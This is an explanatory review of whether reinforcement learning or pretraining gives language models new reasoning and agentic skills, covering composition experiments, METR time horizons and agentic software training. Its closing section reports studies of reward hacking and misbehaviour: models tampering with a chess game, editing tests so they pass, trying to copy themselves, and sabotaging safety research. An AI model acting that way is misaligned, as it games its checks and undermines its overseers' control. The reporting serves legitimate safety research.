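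Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on problems about simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the harder ones in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty. It also used a kind of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and got it right on seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

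The limit on length makes these results less dramatic than they first appear, because the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time if it had more room to write. RL taught it a shorter method, which is a real skill, but differs from learning to solve a kind of problem it previously couldn't solve at any length. Pretraining also mattered, since the small network developed shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data included several reductions in a row. A similar share of isolated reductions wasn't enough.

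### Combining known skills

Much of human skill consists of combining simpler skills, so several groups have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to apply individual functions that change a string of characters. They then used RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the model knew only the basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

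In a post of the same title, Yuan and colleagues add that RL taught the model to combine functions only when the training problems required combination, though simple combinations were enough. RL on single functions just improved the model's performance on those functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions, added ten ways of linking them, and also found that RL substantially improved performance on combinations.

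Other experiments have failed to reproduce this when the model had never seen a combination before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped with chains of three to five small calculations if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct RL on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached 40–48%, depending on the functions, and RL then raised this to about 50–61% with half the token budget.

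*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a good explanation for the disagreement. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems used two to four operations, and RL rewarded a solution only if every step was right. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were typical of the two Qwen models.

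| Supervised training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

In the second row, the model could do each operation perfectly, but RL still failed because the model never happened to produce a complete solution. In the third row, the model produced a few complete solutions, and RL greatly improved both measures. By the fourth row, most of the remaining gain was in pass@1, as in Yue and colleagues' results.

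Google's Gemma-3-1B was an exception. It too had learned both operations without combining them, and it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, yet RL raised its average pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu found that before RL the model had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which may be as little as one success in about 21,000 attempts. That was apparently enough for RL to build on, and a test with 64 or even 1,024 attempts per problem could easily have missed it.

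### The edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether RL's effect depends on how hard a problem is for the base model. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so that lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

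They then gave copies of the model the same amount of RL on problems of different difficulty. On problems with up to ten operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which problems the model trained on. On longer problems, RL could improve pass@128 by up to 42 points. Training worked most reliably on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model usually failed but sometimes solved. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored close to zero. If the training problems were too easy or too hard, the gains at large $k$ shrank or vanished.

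Zhang and colleagues call this zone the edge of competence and use it to reconcile the earlier results. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which web text covers heavily, so their base models could already produce solutions to most of the problems. Studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining covered little. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that the base model catches up only on tasks it already did fairly well.

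The idea also fits most of the other experiments. The 29 problems that Du and colleagues studied were well inside the edge, and Qu's second row was beyond it. Partial credit brought the factory puzzles close enough for RL to work. The idea is less useful for forecasting, because a researcher may not know where the edge is until after training. For example, Gemma looked as incapable as the Qwen models until Qu examined the training problems.

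Pretraining determines which problems are at the edge of the model's ability when RL begins. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the model saw arithmetic in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When this material made up none of pretraining, or only 0.1%, RL on both settings failed to transfer the skill to the second. When very simple examples made up 1%, RL extended the skill to problems with up to 20 operations and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. The base model needed some exposure to the basics in the second setting, but a small amount was enough.

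The researchers also divided a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and RL. Using most of it for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For the longest problems, using about 80% for RL after a short period of mid-training worked better. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on those problems. The best proportion therefore depends on how far the developer wants the model to go beyond what it has already learned, which counts against any forecast that gives RL a fixed share.

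The limit of what a model can solve also moves during training. Once RL has made 12-step problems routine, 16-step problems may come within reach, so Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the training problems as the model improves. If this can continue for many rounds, RL could take a model far from its pretraining data, even though each round only strengthens solutions that have become possible. AlphaZero improved in roughly this way, playing an opponent that got better as it did. Nobody has yet shown how long the process can continue for general reasoning, where somebody has to supply harder problems and a way to check the answers.

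### The mathematics of 2026

New mathematical results are a different kind of evidence because they can't have been in the training data. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was, roughly, that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a certain test at every point, another set of polynomials can reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

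These results refute the idea that a system starting from human text can only reproduce what people have already worked out. Silver and colleagues made a narrower claim about fixed data. Since these models also learned from reward, a defender of the 2021 paper can credit RL with taking them beyond the text. A defender of pretraining can reply that the text contained all the necessary ideas and that RL only made the models more likely to combine them.

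Neither company appears to have published evidence of which training stage made its result possible. The obvious experiment is to give the base model the same problem, tools and computing power, but outsiders can't run it because they don't have access to the base models. The Jacobian conjecture would suit the experiment well, since a computer can check each proposed counterexample almost immediately. Tao's remark doesn't predict the experiment's outcome, because a pretrained model's guesses are very different from a brute-force search.

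If the base model found the counterexample even once in a million attempts, that would be strong evidence against the 2021 claim about fixed data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because base models rarely sustain the long reasoning that such problems require. RL might have contributed the ability to sustain that reasoning rather than the mathematical idea.

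## Where goal-directed action comes from

Most work takes a series of actions whose results are hard to foresee, whereas a contest problem takes one good answer. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix it. The agent has to choose sensible steps, such as reading the payment records before changing any code. It has to use its tools correctly, notice and undo its own mistakes, and it may have to persist for hundreds of steps. It also has to keep working toward the goal of stopping the double charges, not just delete the complaints. Researchers can test each of these abilities, at least roughly, and pretraining seems to contribute more to some than to others.

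### Base models with tools

A language model needs little training beyond prediction to choose steps and use simple tools. In 2022 Shunyu Yao, whose earlier GPT-2 agent had struggled with text games, and several colleagues published ReAct, a way of prompting a language model to alternate between written thoughts and actions. They used PaLM, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and showed it one or two worked examples. With ReAct, PaLM outperformed systems trained specifically for the tasks with imitation learning or RL. It led by 34 percentage points on household chores in a text-based simulated home and by 10 points in a simulated online shop.

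These tasks were short and the commands were simple. Base models are much less dependable on real software projects, and Singhal and colleagues note that tests of agents on such projects give unreliable results before post-training. One likely reason is that pretraining data contains almost no records of agents at work. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for software agents, explains that a public code repository shows which files a programmer changed, but not how they found those files, what else they read, or which error message made them revise a first attempt.

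### Agentic RL on a software fault

Agentic RL trains a model on whole sequences of actions. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast it with RL from preferences, in which the model writes one response and the attempt is over. In agentic RL, the environment changes after each action, and the model sees only part of it, such as the file it has just opened. Training tries to increase

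$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

the average total reward over the model's attempts. Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. In the simplest version, every reward is zero except the last.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on software repair in this way. As an illustration, imagine a calendar program that crashes when someone adds a year to 29 February. One attempt might go like this:

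1. The model receives the problem report and a fresh copy of the project in a sealed container. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. It searches for the code that adds years, and the software adds the results to the text the model can see.
3. It writes a short script that reproduces the crash.
4. It edits the function that identifies leap years. This is the wrong place, and the script crashes again.
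5. It undoes the edit, corrects the function that adds years, and reruns the script successfully.
6. It stops calling tools, which ends the attempt. Running out of steps, text or time would also end it.
7. A grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The attempt earns the reward if the tests for the crash now pass and the older tests still pass.

The reward doesn't show which steps mattered. Microsoft AI spreads the credit evenly over every token the model wrote, so this success makes both the mistaken edit in step 4 and the correction in step 5 more likely.

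Comparing many attempts corrects for this. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the model reproduced the crash in all four successes but in only four of the 12 failures, the advantages for that step add up to about 4.6, so the step becomes more common. If the model made the mistaken edit in one success and three failures, the advantages for that edit add up to zero. A useful early step can therefore be reinforced even though no reward directly follows it. But a long attempt contains many irrelevant steps, and their advantages won't always cancel out in a small group of attempts.

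Long tasks are also slow to learn from. Patel and AJ (2025) point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that longer tasks lengthen every round of training, and that tasks where the model operates a computer often take several hours.

Golubev and colleagues give scores before and after this stage in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, on its own successful attempts, which brought it to 20% on SWE-bench Verified. Agentic RL then raised the score to 39%, without any examples from a stronger model. The model could already complete one repair in five before RL, so reward improved an existing agent rather than creating one. Still, RL nearly doubled the score after the model had already learned from imitating its own successes.

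### Learning from records of agents

Prediction can teach some of the same habits if the data contains examples of them. *daVinci-Dev* took millions of proposed changes to public software and arranged each one in the order an agent might work: the problem, the relevant files, then the edits. A language model wrote short explanations to link the parts. This produced 68.6 billion tokens, and another 3.1 billion came from an agent working in running copies of real projects. The agent's failed attempts were kept, so the data included real error messages and its responses to them. After mid-training on both sets and further post-training, models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters solved 56.1% and 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, although their base models did not specialize in code.

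Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of agent records more directly. They gave copies of one model 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with or without the records, and then fine-tuned every copy in the same way.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
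| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The records made up only about a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the gain. Terminal-Bench scores are noisy, so the drop in the middle row may mean little. Singhal and colleagues included the records to teach the model to use tools over many steps, test its changes and recover from failures. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, pass@k also rose by 2.3 to 4.7 points on four tests, which suggests that the model could repair a wider range of faults, not just the same ones more reliably. None of these comparisons involved RL on the model being tested.

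However, reward had usually played a part earlier. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model that trained on about 300 billion tokens of agent records before post-training. Strong models such as Claude and Qwen3-Coder produced the records, and both had been through RL. Prediction can therefore pass agency from one model to another, but these experiments don't show that prediction could have produced it originally. A better test would use only records of people at work, including their mistakes and reasoning. Such records are scarce.

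What the model predicts in these records also matters. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), which turns finished software projects back into records of an agent building them, trains the model to predict only the agent's thoughts and actions. Singhal and colleagues do much the same, and found that also predicting the computer's responses gave worse results after fine-tuning. LeCun's account might suggest that predicting those responses would help, since they show how the environment behaves. At least in this setting, the model seems to benefit more from imitating the agent than from predicting the environment. *SWE-Universe* (2026), however, describes mid-training on agent records with nothing masked.

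### Seventy-eight demonstrations

In *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each until it succeeded. The records of this work averaged about 42,000 tokens. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these records raised its average score on AgencyBench from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score to only 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency comes from carefully chosen demonstrations and not from large amounts of data.

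That conclusion goes too far. GLM-4.5 already used tools well and had been through RL, and GPT-5 supplied the agent's actions in the demonstrations. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and one of them, building a web version of the board game Gomoku in stages, closely resembles the sample request that Xiao and colleagues print to illustrate their data. On seven other tests of tool use, coding and science, the average gain was about 3.5 points. The experiment is good evidence that a few demonstrations can change how an existing agent approaches familiar kinds of work, but it doesn't show that 78 examples could turn a base model into an agent.

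### Longer tasks since 2024

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of persistence. It times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon. The fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also hides a lot of variation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

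| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The later figures are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test contained few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update with longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information's report on the update.

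Progress has sped up since reasoning models appeared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the latest update. The historical rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and the latest rate by about 10. If the horizon had kept doubling about every 210 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, the best models would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, well short of a working week.

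*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows an even larger change on more varied work. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

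### Why timing can't separate the causes

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress, including METR's, and finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But a graph of scores against dates can't separate the effect of heavier RL from the effects of other changes. Within a few months of heavier RL arriving, models also began to write out long chains of thought, and developers gave them more computation when answering. Base models and the software that connects models to tools also improved, and some developers began mid-training on records of agents.

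Time horizons were also growing before reasoning RL. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019. For most of that period, developers improved models mainly through pretraining, followed by fairly light fine-tuning and RLHF. Some persistence therefore came with better prediction, and based on timing alone, at most the speed-up could be attributed to reasoning RL.

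A modest improvement in reliability can also look like a large gain on METR's scale. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. Halving the risk to 0.5% doubles that to about 138 steps. An agent can reduce the risk by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. METR's researchers thought that greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes were the main reasons for longer horizons. RL on long tasks directly rewards recovery, so it is a plausible cause of the speed-up, but so is mid-training on transcripts of agents recovering from mistakes.

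Part of the speed-up may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If horizons doubled every 185 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the start of 2024 would have had a horizon of around ten minutes. Models would then have crossed part of this easier range in the year reasoning models arrived. The easier range can't explain the rapid gains since then, which came on much longer tasks.

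Other errors affect the length of the horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Greenblatt's forecast is a useful check on strong claims for RL. He had seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaling up RL could bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only about a quarter of that, and he saw no very large jumps despite much more RL. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so the forecast was more wrong about timing than direction. Even so, steady progress from many sources fits the record at least as well as one breakthrough in training.

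### How far the gains spread

Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and now leads model development at Cursor, doubts that practice on software makes models better at unrelated work, as it should if RL taught them to act in general. On Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he said that RL on language models "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much". In his view, it can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, with fairly little effort, but leave it ordinary at others. In 2022 he would have taken a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics as a sign that AI was solved, but when models reached that standard, most programming jobs still needed people. He proposes including economically useful tasks in the training.

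Epoch AI's fourth measure, which shows no speed-up, fits this view. It comes from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such conditions. However, the data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could be hard to detect.

METR's November update also found a difference between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real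 work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Some training transfers more widely. For example, practice on mathematics and science helped Microsoft AI's model with software. Patel and AJ describe how o3 can work out where someone took a photograph by zooming in, reasoning about details and running calculations, although they say OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it for this. METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons outside software, though their lengths differ greatly.

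The Remote Labor Index is probably the strongest evidence against the view that the gains are narrow, because it covers varied freelance projects whose results people have to judge. But developers can now train on a much wider range of work. Microsoft AI, for example, generated more than 150 simulated workplaces with 130,000 tasks, some with over 50 tools, and used AI judges where a program couldn't check the result. A high score on varied work may mean that RL generalises, as Amodei expects, or that its tasks now cover most of what the test contains, as Nair recommends. Telling these apart requires knowing what the models trained on, which the leading developers don't publish. The difference may not matter much to a user, but an agent that depends on coverage will fail more often on tasks unlike those it trained on.

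### Unwanted goals

The source of agency also matters for safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that imitation and RL both produce agency, so a developer could not avoid unwanted goals by training a model only to predict. People try to stay alive, and some deceive others to get what they want, so a system that learns to imitate people may do the same. RL adds a separate danger. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so training for success can favour seeking power or resisting shutdown. A capable enough system might also take control of its own reward.

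Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They therefore object to imitating people, not to prediction itself. Their argument about imitation resembles the one in "Simulators", except that Janus distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. That distinction offers little protection once a character can run commands on a real computer.

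The argument shows that both routes could produce unwanted goals, but not how strong each effect is. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research compared reasoning models with models trained mainly on preferences. They told the models to win at chess against a powerful program. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game without further prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

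*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) similarly compared models such as o1 with preference-trained ones, looking for instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it achieve other goals. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Both studies compare models that differ in much more than RL. A reasoning model may cheat at chess partly because it is better at working out that it will lose.

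Holding to a goal also differs from being good at reaching it. Everitt and colleagues separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measure how well a model does each part of a task, use the results to predict how well it could do the whole task, and compare that prediction with its actual performance. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. The study doesn't isolate the effect of RL, but a developer could do so by applying the same method to one model before and after RL training.

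Rewards can also train a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. According to Patel and AJ, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. Microsoft AI notes that some loopholes remain despite its precautions against cheating. For instance, a model can change how the programming language checks equality so that a wrong answer matches the right one. Such cheating is natural under RL because a reward strengthens the actions that led to it, even if they involved cheating.

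The most informative experiment follows one model through training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage AI safety research. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

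The researchers then repeated the RL with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewards favoured the same actions in both cases, so they alone can't explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that pretraining had linked cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that the new prompt broke the link. If they are right, reward strengthened the cheating, but pretraining on human text determined which other behaviours came with it.
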